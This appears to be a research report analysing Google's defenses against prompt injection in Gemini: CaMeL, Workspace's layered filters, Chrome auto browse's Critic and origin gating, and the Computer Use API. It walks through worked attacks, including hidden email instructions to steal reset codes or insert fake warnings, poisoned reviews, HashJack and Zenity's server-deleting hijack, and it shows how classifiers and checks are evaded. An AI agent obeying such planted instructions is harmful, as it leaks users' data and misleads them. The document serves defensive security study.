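CaMeL also can't plan for a request like "do what Anna asks in her email", because the steps depend on text that the privileged model never receives. Nasr and colleagues noted this limit in designs of this kind. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on agents succeed much more often with such requests than when the user names the action. CaMeL is safer there largely because it can't do the task as asked. A group from Google, IBM, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accepts this trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes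 their description of designs that deliberately keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, linked three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a trigger with instructions to send the data to an outside email address.

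The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, with the attacker's instruction inside it, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. In *Focus on Agents*, Google had warned that attackers could hijack the communication between agents that are individually secure.

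Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with their extension. The benchmark barely detects the flaw they demonstrated, so a rate near zero doesn't show that a system is free of it. They ran the agents without policies, so these rates show only the benefit of fixing the plans in advance.

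Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to fit into the design because they normally look again before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner, while a quarantined vision model reported what was on the screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

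Attackers could still choose which branch the agent takes. For example, an advertisement made to look like a cookie banner could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site. A policy is little help, because the effect of a click, unlike that of sending an email, depends on what is under the pointer.

### What Google has put into products

In October 2025 Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that security capabilities based on the three principles were "rolling out across Google agents", but they didn't say which agents had which capabilities. Díaz and colleagues write that Google already combines deterministic and model-based checks. In the paper's abstract, though, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the approach an "aspirational framework". The $100 and $500 limits are an example, not a named product's settings.

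Google clearly uses some of these ideas. Workspace and Chrome ask users to confirm certain risky actions, and Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford describe security controls in Google Cloud's platform for companies that build their own agents.

CaMeL's influence is easiest to see in Chrome, where a separate model checks each proposed action without reading the raw web page. Parker credits both the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration. But Chrome's planning model reads web pages, unlike CaMeL's privileged model. Neither Parker nor Kotsovinos and Flynn list CaMeL's interpreter or tags among the protections in Google's products, so CaMeL itself appears to still be a research project.

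## What stands between a malicious email and a Workspace user?

In June 2025, Google described several layers that protect people who use Gemini in Workspace or the Gemini app from emails with hidden instructions: classifiers that scan retrieved text, reminders in the prompt, the hardened model, a filter for links and images, a confirmation step for risky actions, and notices to the user. Almost all of these layers can apply to an attempt to steal data, including some that follow fixed rules. An attack that puts a false message in Gemini's answer may face only the layers that rely on a model's judgment.

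### One email, two attacks

Suppose an attacker sends a user what looks like an ordinary delivery notice. Below the visible text is a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which Gemini can read but the user can't see. It tells Gemini to find a password reset code elsewhere in the mailbox and get it to the attacker. It also tells Gemini to end its summary of the email with a warning that someone has broken into the user's account and a phone number that the attacker will answer. ChannelE2E's *Google Gemini for Workspace Vulnerable to Indirect Prompt Injection* reported that Gemini displayed a similar warning, with a lookalike of a Google address, in Martin and Yeung's tests for the security company HiddenLayer.

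Gmail's filters are the first defense. Google says they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure injections. A malicious delivery notice with no attachment or dangerous link has few signs a spam filter could detect. If the email reaches the inbox and the user asks for a summary of unread mail, Gemini's own defenses have to deal with it.

| Layer | What it inspects | Stolen reset code | False warning |
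|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Emails and files that Gemini retrieves | Can remove the email | Can remove the email |
| Security thought reinforcement | Nothing; it adds reminders to the prompt | Can steer Gemini back to the summary | Can steer Gemini back to the summary |
| Hardened model | The whole prompt | Can ignore the instruction | Can ignore it, but Google trained on thefts |
| Link and image filter | Links and images in the answer | Stops external images and suspicious links | Removes suspicious links, not phone numbers |
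| User confirmation | Certain actions before they happen | Stops the theft if it needs such an action and the user refuses | No effect |
| Notice to the user | Whether another layer has acted | Informs the user afterward | Informs the user afterward |

### Classifiers and reminders

Google trains the content classifiers on a catalog of vulnerabilities and attacks that it built partly from outside researchers' reports. When a user asks Gemini about Workspace data, the classifiers check the retrieved emails and files for malicious instructions. In Google's diagram, Gemini gives no answer if everything it retrieved is malicious, leaves out the malicious items if only some are, and otherwise answers normally. Writing the instructions in white text shouldn't help the attacker here, because it hides them from the user but not from the software.

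An attacker might succeed by rewording the email. They can send drafts to their own Gmail account, ask Gemini for a summary, and keep rewriting until one works. Nasr and colleagues beat several detectors by repeated rewriting, although they could also see the detectors' confidence scores. Willison had this situation in mind when he dismissed filters that catch 99% of attacks.

Classifiers can also flag harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection emailed to someone who works in security. Google hasn't published a false alarm rate for its classifiers.

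Security thought reinforcement surrounds retrieved content with reminders that Gemini should do what the user asked and ignore any instructions in that content. The Warning defense that Shi and colleagues tested forbade only the disclosure of private information. Google's reminders should therefore also apply to the false warning about the user's account.

It isn't entirely clear how this layer works. Google's text describes reminders, but its diagram also shows a reasoning step that can block a response after the classifiers have let the content through. The Hacker News described the technique as spotlighting, which puts markers inside the untrusted text. Google's own wording is closer to the Warning defense, which held up far better than spotlighting against adaptive attacks, but the company has published no test of the version in its products.

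The reminders are given to a model that Google had already trained to ignore planted instructions. Google DeepMind says the attacks used in that training targeted sensitive information, which would include a reset code. The false warning requires only an extra sentence in a summary, with no function call or private data, so the training may help less against it. Google's published attack tests don't cover this case.

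### Links, images and actions

If Gemini obeys the hidden paragraph, the remaining defenses depend on how it tries to carry out the instructions. It might write an image whose address contains the reset code, the method Rehberger used against Bard in 2023. Gemini formats its answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images, and a sanitizer blocks any image with an external address, so the browser never contacts the attacker's server. Google says this protects Gemini from attacks like EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak data through an image without the user clicking anything. The rule applies whether or not an address looks dangerous, so the wording of the email can't change the outcome.

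Ordinary links get a weaker check. Google looks for suspicious ones with the help of Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and Gemini replaces them with the words "suspicious link removed". An attacker's new site may not be listed as dangerous yet. A link to it could send the attacker a stolen code if the user clicked it, or take the user from a false warning to a fake sign-in page. A false warning that contains only a phone number has no link to check.

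Gemini might also try to send the code with a tool, but it has to ask the user before taking certain actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all calendar events on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three it found and waits for approval. Someone who had asked only for a summary would have good reason to refuse if Gemini asked to email a stranger.

Confirmation protects only the actions that Google has selected, and an action that looks harmless can still leak data. In one case, Gemini copied a user's meetings into a calendar event that the attacker could read. Confirmation doesn't stop the false warning, because Gemini takes no action beyond writing its answer.

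When another defense stops an attack, Gemini shows a notification with a link to a help article. The notification can teach people to recognize attacks, but if the other defenses all miss the delivery notice, the user sees only the attacker's false warning.

Google explains on its Workspace help page that Gemini may use only part of the user's content, or none of it, if it finds something malicious. Google gives the example of a request to summarize several emails, one of them malicious, and says Gemini "may not respond". That is stricter than the June 2025 diagram, in which Gemini would leave out the malicious email and summarize the rest. Refusing the whole request keeps the data safe, but it would let anyone who knows a user's address disable the summary by sending an email designed to be caught.

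The equivalent page for the Gemini app, Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, has the same example. It also advises caution with two other sources of untrusted text: other people's public Gemini chats, and web apps that strangers have made in Canvas, a Gemini feature.

### Protections for longer tasks

Gemini can now browse websites and run code, so it can send data to an outside address without displaying an image or waiting for a click. In its undated account of the protections for these tasks, Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, so it adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. If the delivery notice told Gemini to visit a web address containing the reset code, these rules could block the visit even if the classifiers missed the email.

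A component called the Action Safety Agent checks actions on websites and in connected apps. Just before Gemini changes something, the agent compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. It pauses for confirmation if the action could have serious consequences, even when the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool or site.

The Action Safety Agent resembles the user instruction classifier, but that classifier never received the retrieved data. Google doesn't specify whether the steps the agent reviews include text from emails and web pages. If they do, an attacker could try to mislead both Gemini and the agent with the same text.

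Policy Guardian inspects commands, scripts and file edits before Gemini runs them. Fixed rules quickly approve routine ones, and a language model judges the unclear ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or send Gemini back to find a safer method. Google presents it mainly as protection against Gemini's own shortcuts, such as running a command that affects too many files, but it would also examine a command that came from an injected email. Gemini hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages.

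These additions make theft and sabotage harder but do little about the false warning, because a sentence in a summary involves no outside address, command or account change.

Workspace Studio, a tool for automating routine tasks, has its own layers of defense. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes classifiers that include a self-reflection check. The check monitors the prompt, the retrieved content and the output, and halts the automation, or flow, if the content has diverted it. Self-reflection did badly in Shi and colleagues' adaptive tests, but the check in Studio may work differently.

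Studio also gives each flow its own credentials with only the permissions its task needs. A flow set up to send email can't open Drive, so a trigger that hijacks it can't steal documents. This wouldn't protect the reset code, because the flow has access to Gmail, where the code is. An approval setting would help more, because it can require the owner's approval before the flow emails anyone outside the organization.

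Administrators can also block Gemini from using certain Drive files, such as those labeled "Financial". This protects those files even if every detector fails, because Gemini can't leak a file it never receives. But someone has to label the files correctly, and Gemini can't use them for legitimate requests either.

### How Google updates the layers

Gavish describes a cycle for Workspace in which Google catalogs new attacks from its own red teams and from outsiders, generates variants of them, and uses the variants to update and retest the defenses. Some of the outside reports come from live hacking events where invited researchers try features before release.

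The fixed rules are the quickest defenses to change. A central policy engine holds the settings for links, for which tools Gemini can use, and for which tools it can use one after another (tool chaining). Google can change these settings without retraining a model, and it can block a newly discovered attack with a regular expression, a pattern that matches particular text. An attacker can get around that block by rewording the text, but the block gives Google time to work on the defenses that take longer to change.

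Tool chaining rules don't depend on the attacker's wording. A rule could make Gemini ask the user before sending email if it has read a message from a stranger. But some users want Gemini to read such messages and then send email, a problem Díaz and colleagues noted with rules based only on the order of actions.

Google retrains its classifiers on the new variants and holds some back for testing. For defenses that use a language model, it rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best on an agreed measure of effectiveness. It also uses the new attacks to train Gemini itself.

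### Simula and the 75% gain

The variants come from Simula, which Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, present as a general method for producing training data where real examples are scarce. Davidson and Harkous (2026), in *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*, explain how it works:

1. A language model breaks a subject into categories and subcategories, while a critic model merges or removes weak ones.
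2. Simula writes scenarios for these categories and several different versions of each scenario.
3. It makes a chosen share of the scenarios more difficult.
4. Critic models ask separately whether each answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because a model tends to agree with anything that sounds plausible.

Planning the categories first should keep the data from clustering around the most common kind of attack. This addresses a weakness in the training data for Gemini 2.5, where new triggers probably resembled Google's seed examples. Simula doesn't need seed examples, but the Workspace team starts from its catalog, so the variants may still resemble known attacks.

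Gavish reports a 75% gain in data production, not in the share of attacks the defenses stop. He doesn't give a baseline or say whether the gain is in speed or volume.

More data also doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Davidson and Harkous tested Simula in five areas, including mathematics, law and cybersecurity, by training a small model on data that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced. The full method consistently beat simpler ones with fewer examples. Harder examples improved accuracy in mathematics by 10% but made the results in law worse. They didn't test prompt injection detection, though Google uses Simula's data to train Gemini's safety classifiers.

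### What Google measures

Google tests retrained classifiers on attack variants it held back from training, which shows whether they recognize new versions of attacks already in the catalog. It also simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications, with and without a changed defense. These simulations are more informative for a user, because an attack also has to get past the other protections.

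Google's accounts of these defenses include no results from either test and no attack success rate for all the layers combined. The nearest figure is TAP's 6.2% success rate on the calendar against Gemini 2.5 with the Warning defense. That test did not include content classifiers, an image filter or a confirmation step.

Outsiders can't calculate the missing figure by multiplying the 6.2% by the classifiers' miss rate. If the classifiers missed a random one in ten of these triggers, the 6.2% would fall to about 0.6%. But an attacker would search for triggers that get past the classifiers and still work on Gemini, so the real rate could be much higher. It could also be lower, if text that works on Gemini is hard to write without a classifier detecting it.

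Measuring how well the defenses work together would take an adaptive attack on the finished product with every layer switched on. Google would also need to report thefts and false messages separately, because a good result for theft could come mostly from layers that don't stop false messages.

### Injections found on the web and in email

Google's published measurement of real injections is its April 2026 search of Common Crawl, which found many pranks and few serious attacks. The more elaborate injections included promotional text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool, and one that lured AI agents to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. Google considered injections benign when site owners used them to add useful context to AI summaries.

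According to @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), one prank told assistants to behave like a small bird. One site tried to steal a computer's address, password file and login keys by having them emailed. Google thought the site's owner was running an experiment. Google found no significant number of attacks using the methods researchers published in 2025.

The search probably missed triggers with original wording, and it did not cover social media, which Google left for a separate study. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

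Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also searched the web and, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But they found the same injection templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organized tools rather than isolated experiments. That is somewhat more worrying than Google's picture of individual site owners playing pranks.

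Google has published no comparable measurement for email, although it runs Gmail and its classifiers already look for malicious instructions there. Even the share of messages they flag would be informative, despite the false alarms. The evidence from email comes from Barracuda, which sells email security. Mascellino (2026) reported in October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the company had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

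## How does Chrome limit a browsing agent that has been hijacked?

Before Chrome carries out an action its browsing agent proposes, a second model that hasn't read the web page checks the action against the user's request. Chrome also limits the sites on which the agent can act, and the agent should stop and ask the user before it pays for something or sends a message. These checks make it hard for a planted instruction to lead the agent to an unrelated site. They do much less against an attack that stays on the site where the user sent the agent. Google hasn't published how often attacks succeed.

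### Why an agent weakens the separation between websites

Browsers keep websites apart by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port that identifies where a page comes from. Under the same-origin policy, a script on a shop's page can't read the webmail open in the next tab. Chrome reinforces this with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating system processes. The separation matters because, after a user signs in to a site, the browser sends proof of the login with each later request. Anyone who can steer the browser to the user's mail site can therefore open the mailbox.

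A browsing agent has to work across sites to be useful. In an example from Parker, it collects ingredients on a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. The agent's model reads both sites into one prompt, and the same-origin policy does not control what a model does with text it has read. An injected instruction on the recipe site could therefore send an unrestricted agent to any site where the user is logged in, with the user's access. Parker compares this to a bypass of Site Isolation.

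As with email, an injection does the most harm when the agent can also retrieve private data and send it out. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces full data theft in AI browsers to that combination. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026), a co-founder of the AI agent security vendor Zenity, calls these openings design choices rather than vulnerabilities.

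Google added Gemini to Chrome in September 2025 and published its security design for agents that December. The agent, called auto browse, arrived on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). It began as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States. Testers had it collect tax documents, file expense reports and check whether their bills were paid, according to Tabriz's *The new era of browsing*. With the user's permission, it can also sign in to sites through Google Password Manager. Dsilva's *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026) announced its release on Android phones in the United States in August. It reached subscribers in India by mid-October.

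### One shopping task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a well-reviewed kettle for under $40 and put it in a shop's cart. The user is logged in to the shop and to a webmail account, and has shared one open email with the agent because it contains a discount code. The email also shows the user's home address. An attacker has posted a review of one of the kettles, and the review contains a trigger that tells the agent to find a password reset code in the mailbox and send it to the attacker.

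The agent works in a loop. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, Chrome checks the proposal, the browser carries it out, and the planner reads the result. The planner will read the trigger in a review because the review comes from the same origin as the price. Google uses spotlighting to make the planner favor the user's instructions over the page's, and it has trained Gemini on known attacks. Spotlighting did little against adaptive attacks in tests on Gemini 2.0, so an attacker who refines the wording may well get past this stage.

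While the planner works, a classifier checks the same page for text that deliberately targets the model. If it finds any, Chrome won't let the agent act on that content. The check needn't add much delay because it runs alongside the planner. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

If the trigger works, the planner proposes opening the webmail site. Google's design includes Agent Origin Sets, two lists of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent can read from read-only origins, and it can read, click and type on read-writable ones. A gating function, which is a variant of the model that checks the agent's actions, decides whether a new origin is relevant enough to join a list. It doesn't see page content, so the instructions in the review can't reach it. Webmail has little to do with a request for a kettle, so the gating function should reject the site. Chrome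 enforces the lists in code, but a model decides which origins to add.

The attacker might settle for the home address, which the planner already has from the shared email. The attacker could have the planner write a URL that contains the home address and then open it, as Rehberger did with image links in Bard. Chrome has a deterministic check that restricts URLs written by the model to known, public ones. Nobody has published a page whose URL contains this user's street and house number, so the check should block the visit even if every model in the system has been fooled.

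The planner could also type the home address into a new review on the shop's site, where the attacker could read it. The Origin Sets allow this because the shop is a read-writable origin. The next defense is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. It checks each proposed action after the planner has finished and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, and no unfiltered web content. Posting a review doesn't help add a kettle to the cart, so the Critic should veto it and send the planner the reason. The planner then tries another approach, and it can return control to the user if its proposals keep failing.

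Finally, Chrome involves the user in some steps. The agent must ask before it visits a sensitive site, such as a bank or medical service, which a deterministic check identifies from a list. It also asks before it signs in with the password manager, and the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words, and either get permission or have the user complete the step. If the trigger led the agent to checkout, the user should see the order before any money moved. A log in the tab shows each step as it happens, and the user can stop the task at any time.

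Chrome similarly separates read and write calls to tools that aren't websites, and it checks whether the calls suit the task.

### Attacks the checks could miss

The Origin Sets are weakest on sites where the attacker's text and the user's private data share an origin. Webmail is the clearest case. If the user asks the agent to answer some email, the mail site has to be read-writable, and it contains the attacker's instructions, the private messages and the button that sends mail. The Origin Sets then can't stop instructions in one email from getting the agent to send the attacker other emails, so protection depends on the Critic and user confirmation. Shared documents and social networks have the same problem.

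An attack can also resemble what the user wanted. In the kettle task, a false review might lead the planner to pick the attacker's product as the best kettle under $40. The planner then proposes adding it to the cart, and the Critic has no basis for rejecting that action. The harm is small, and human shoppers fall for false reviews too. The harm would be much larger if the user had asked the agent to pay a plumber's invoice and a trigger changed only the account number. The Critic could not distinguish this from the payment the user requested, and only a user who checked the number would notice.

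Parker doesn't list what the Critic's metadata includes. For a click, it might be the type of action, the site and the label of the button or product. A seller on a marketplace chooses the product's name, so an attacker could use it to get a few words to the Critic. Chrome could remove such text, but then the Critic might not be able to tell a kettle from a gift card. Google claims only that web content can't poison the Critic "directly", which fairly describes a design that limits what an attacker can send to the Critic but may not block it entirely.

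The user instruction classifier, a similar check, did well in the white paper's tests, but those results are weak evidence about the Critic, which has less information about each action and has to judge many more kinds of task. Chrome's planner also gets feedback when the Critic rejects a proposal, while the trigger is still in its prompt. A hijacked planner might use that feedback to describe the same harmful step in a more acceptable way. Chrome limits this by returning control to the user after repeated failures, but Parker doesn't give the number of attempts.

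Confirmations depend on the user. Kanchwala (2026) tried auto browse for *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* and warned that a habit of tapping "yes" defeats their purpose. She advises that the agent fill the cart and the user press the payment button. This is safer than approving a summary because the user sees the shop's checkout page instead of the agent's description of it. In Google's illustration of a T-shirt purchase, the agent leaves the last step to the user in this way.

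The agent might also fail to ask the user for confirmation. Fixed lists determine which sites are sensitive, but deciding whether a click is consequential can take judgment, and Dsilva promises confirmation only before "some sensitive tasks". For example, the agent might not ask before changing the delivery address on a shopping account, because the change involves no immediate payment and may not look like a purchase or a message.

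### Does Chrome now track what the agent can read?

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version of origin gating was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Parker doesn't say what this meant for reading, but Chrome probably limited where the agent could click and type without keeping a separate list of what it could read.

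That would remove two protections. In the full design, Chrome hides embedded frames that come from unrelated origins, so a malicious advertisement on the shop's page never reaches the planner. Google considers advertisements a serious route for attacks and gives them priority in its automated tests. The full design also allows only data from a limited set of origins to pass to the sites where the agent can act. Without a list for reading, that guarantee is weaker, although the agent still can't type stolen data into a site that the gating function has refused.

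Google doesn't appear to have announced that the read-only set is now in use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), its most detailed later account, describes limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and preventing it from acting on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. It doesn't mention separate lists for reading and acting, and neither do Tabriz and Dsilva. Google may have made the change without saying so, but a company deciding whether to allow auto browse can't assume that it has.

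Berschadski's August 2026 account describes some additional controls for companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium. Rules against data loss apply to the agent as they do to employees, and the agent can't open or export data unless its user is allowed to. These rules help when an attacker steers the agent toward data its user can't access, but they help less when the user has legitimate access to both the data and the place where the attacker wants it, which is common in a mailbox. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background, so an investigator can distinguish them from the user's own visits.

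### Red teaming, rewards and the missing success rate

Google tests these defenses as a whole with automated red teaming. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, language models expand the set, and the system builds malicious sites in an isolated environment to try to derail the agent. The tests focus on attacks that can reach many people, such as those in social media posts, and on lasting harm, such as unwanted payments and stolen credentials. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change to Chrome, and automatic updates deliver fixes quickly.

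Google evidently has an attack success rate for Chrome's agent but hasn't published it. Parker gives no figure, and neither does Berschadski eight months later. Anthropic has published its own rates for Claude in a browser. A rate for Chrome would be most useful alongside the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the number of confirmations it requests, because a browser could reach a very low attack success rate by vetoing almost everything or asking the user to confirm every click.

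Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000, through its Chrome reward program, for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Google's separate program for AI products has the same maximum, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections. The Chrome terms fit a design in which Google expects a web page to fool the planner sometimes, since researchers earn the reward by getting past the limits around the planner.

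### Injections that outsiders demonstrated

The first notable injection against Gemini in Chrome, which Cato Networks (2025) called HashJack, came before Google published the design. It hides instructions in the part of a web address after the # sign, which browsers normally use to jump to a place on a page and don't send to the website. The page itself can be legitimate, and its owner would see nothing wrong. But the AI browsers that Cato tested passed the full address to their assistants, which read the hidden text. The possible effects included false medical advice, fake support numbers and, for assistants that could take actions, data theft.

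Perplexity and Microsoft fixed their browsers against HashJack. Hackread's *HashJack Attack Uses URL ‘#’ to Control AI Browser Behavior* reports that Google rated the problem low in severity and closed the report in October 2025 as intended behavior it wouldn't fix. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), restrictions in Gemini reduced the risk without removing it. The low rating made some sense for an assistant that mostly answered questions, but it makes less sense for an agent that can click. A web address is also the kind of metadata that a checker like the Critic might receive, and Google hasn't explained whether Chrome removes the text after the # before the Critic or the gating function receives the address.

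The broadest outside test came from Zenity, which presented attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. The triggers were in ordinary emails, calendar invitations and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that the researchers made Gemini in Chrome delete the victim's Amazon Web Services servers. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) adds that Gemini tried to block access to programs running on the user's computer, but the researchers quickly bypassed the block. Deleting servers is as consequential as most purchases, so Chrome should have asked the user to confirm first. Neither report explains whether it did, or which of Google's checks failed.

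Chrome still did better than the others. Zenity couldn't get Gemini to tamper with local files and had difficulty getting it to open a malicious address, though it eventually did. In Perplexity's Comet, a calendar invitation led to control of the whole computer. Google was also the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported, and it paid the researchers $1,000. Bargury says fixed filters and human reviews made some browser agents, which he doesn't name, harder to attack. This is consistent with Chrome's results. Other makers' confirmations weren't always enough, since Zenity also hijacked Claude's extension in the mode that asks before acting.

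In all five browsers, a malicious page could plant false entries in the browsing history, and an assistant that later summarized the history would treat them as facts about the user. The Critic has little to veto, because the user asked for the summary and the attack involves no forbidden action. Like the false warning in a Workspace email, the false entries corrupt what the assistant tells the user.

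CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* quotes Bargury as saying that the problem isn't a bug that anyone can patch away. Google's patches seem to have worked against the particular attacks, but they don't show how Chrome would do against new ones. Perplexity's first two attempts to block one of Zenity's attacks on Comet failed.

### Ordinary bugs in the Gemini panel

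Other reports about Gemini in Chrome describe conventional software flaws. The most serious, CVE-2026-0628, let a malicious browser extension take over the panel where Gemini appears. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with basic permissions could run its own code there. Extensions are allowed to alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, but Chrome gives the panel extra privileges so that Gemini can do complex tasks. Code in the panel could turn on the camera and microphone without consent, take screenshots of other sites and read local files. The user only had to install the extension and open Gemini.

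Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) gives its severity score as 8.8 out of 10. The attack didn't depend on a model misreading anything, so training Gemini to ignore injected instructions wouldn't have helped.

The same flaw, CVE-2026-0628, which Google had already fixed, returned to the news in September 2026 under the name BragJack. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, lists Chrome among five affected products. According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*, researchers at Forever Security used an extension to send Chrome the commands that Gemini would normally send, and the browser carried them out. They called a variant of this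 "prompt forcing" because the attacker gives the agent an order directly instead of hiding one in something it reads. The researchers received $7,000 for the Chrome flaw.

An attacker could still combine an injection with an ordinary bug, using the injection to bring the agent to a page that exploits an old flaw and takes over the browser itself. Trail of Bits warns that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Chrome's automatic updates shorten the time that flaws stay unpatched, and Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using Gemini to find, sort and patch them faster.

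## What protection do developers get when they build agents on Gemini?

A developer who builds an agent on Gemini gets a model that Google has trained to resist injections, a service that rates each action the agent proposes, and an optional scan for hidden instructions. The developer has to supply the other protections, such as an isolated machine for the agent and limits on the sites it can open, because the developer's software calls Gemini through an API and decides what happens to each answer. Google has to supply these protections in its own coding agents, Gemini CLI, Jules and Antigravity, and outside researchers have found injection flaws in all three.

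### Project Mariner

Google tried out some of these protections in Project Mariner, a prototype agent released on 11 December 2024 that operated websites through an experimental Chrome extension. According to MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases*, the agent could type, scroll or click only in the active tab, and it asked the user for final confirmation before certain actions. Keeping to one tab made it easier for the user to watch the agent. But the restriction didn't limit which sites the agent could open in that tab, and injected instructions would often direct it to a different site.

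Zenity's *A New Landing Spot for AI Agents* quotes Google as "working to ensure the model learns to prioritize user instructions" over third-party injections. This statement describes a training goal and doesn't include how often attacks still worked.

On its *Project Mariner* page, Google DeepMind offered the prototype to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States and promised to bring its abilities to the Gemini API. In October 2025, Google released a model for developers, versions of which were already powering Mariner. By spring 2026, Wikipedia's *Project Mariner* entry described the prototype in the past tense.

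### How a Computer Use agent takes a step

Google presented the new model on 7 October 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). It is Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training in using graphical interfaces, mainly web browsers. An agent built on it works in a loop:

1. The developer's program sends Gemini the user's request and a screenshot.
2. Gemini proposes one action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen.
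3. A safety service outside the model assesses the action. The answer can carry one of three verdicts: allowed, needs confirmation, or blocked.
4. The developer's program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the page's current address.

The successor models follow the same loop. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for this work and lists Gemini 4 Argon as also supported. These models can operate phones and desktop computers as well as browsers, and they add a short statement of intent to each action.

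The safety service can't block an action itself, so the developer's program has to act on its verdict. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation, but its sample code makes that easy to do by accident. The main sample for carrying out actions doesn't check the verdict. A later sample does, but its confirmation function prints the reason and always returns "continue" until the developer replaces that line with a real question to the user. An agent built from these samples unchanged could make a purchase without asking the user.

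For the current models, Google sorts the actions that may need confirmation into seven categories:

- payments;
- changes to health, financial or government records;
- emails and chat messages;
- new accounts;
- changes to files, including sharing and deletion;
- cookie and privacy prompts;
- legal agreements.

Developers can turn off user confirmation for some categories of action. In Google's example, an agent that archives old log files runs with confirmation off for the file category. That suits the task, but if the agent then encountered an injected instruction to delete files, it would not ask the user for confirmation.

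An attacker who wants private data may not need any of these actions. One method, which worked on Bard in 2023, is to make the agent open a web address that contains the data. This doesn't clearly belong to any category, though Google's service might treat it as sharing data.

Developers will find it hard to fill such gaps with their own rules. Their program can check an address the agent proposes to open or text it proposes to type, but a click reaches the program as two coordinates and a statement of intent. The model also writes that statement, so if a web page has misled the model, the statement may be misleading too.

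### What the developer has to add

| Protection | What Google supplies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each action | A verdict from the safety service | Act on the verdict in code |
| User confirmation | Seven categories of action | Ask the user, showing what will happen |
| Injection detection | A scan of screenshots | Turn it on |
| Isolation | A sample container, a sealed-off environment for running programs | Run the agent in one, or on a virtual machine |
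| Limits on websites | Advice to use an allowlist or a blocklist | Write the list and enforce it |
| Records | The proposed actions and their stated intent | Log prompts, screenshots, verdicts and every action taken |

Google also advises developers to clean user-written text before it enters a prompt, to screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, and to start each task from a known state. This division of work makes some sense, because Google can't know which sites an expense-filing agent needs, and a developer who only tests their own website has little reason to use every protection. But a developer who skips a line of the documentation may never notice that a protection is missing.

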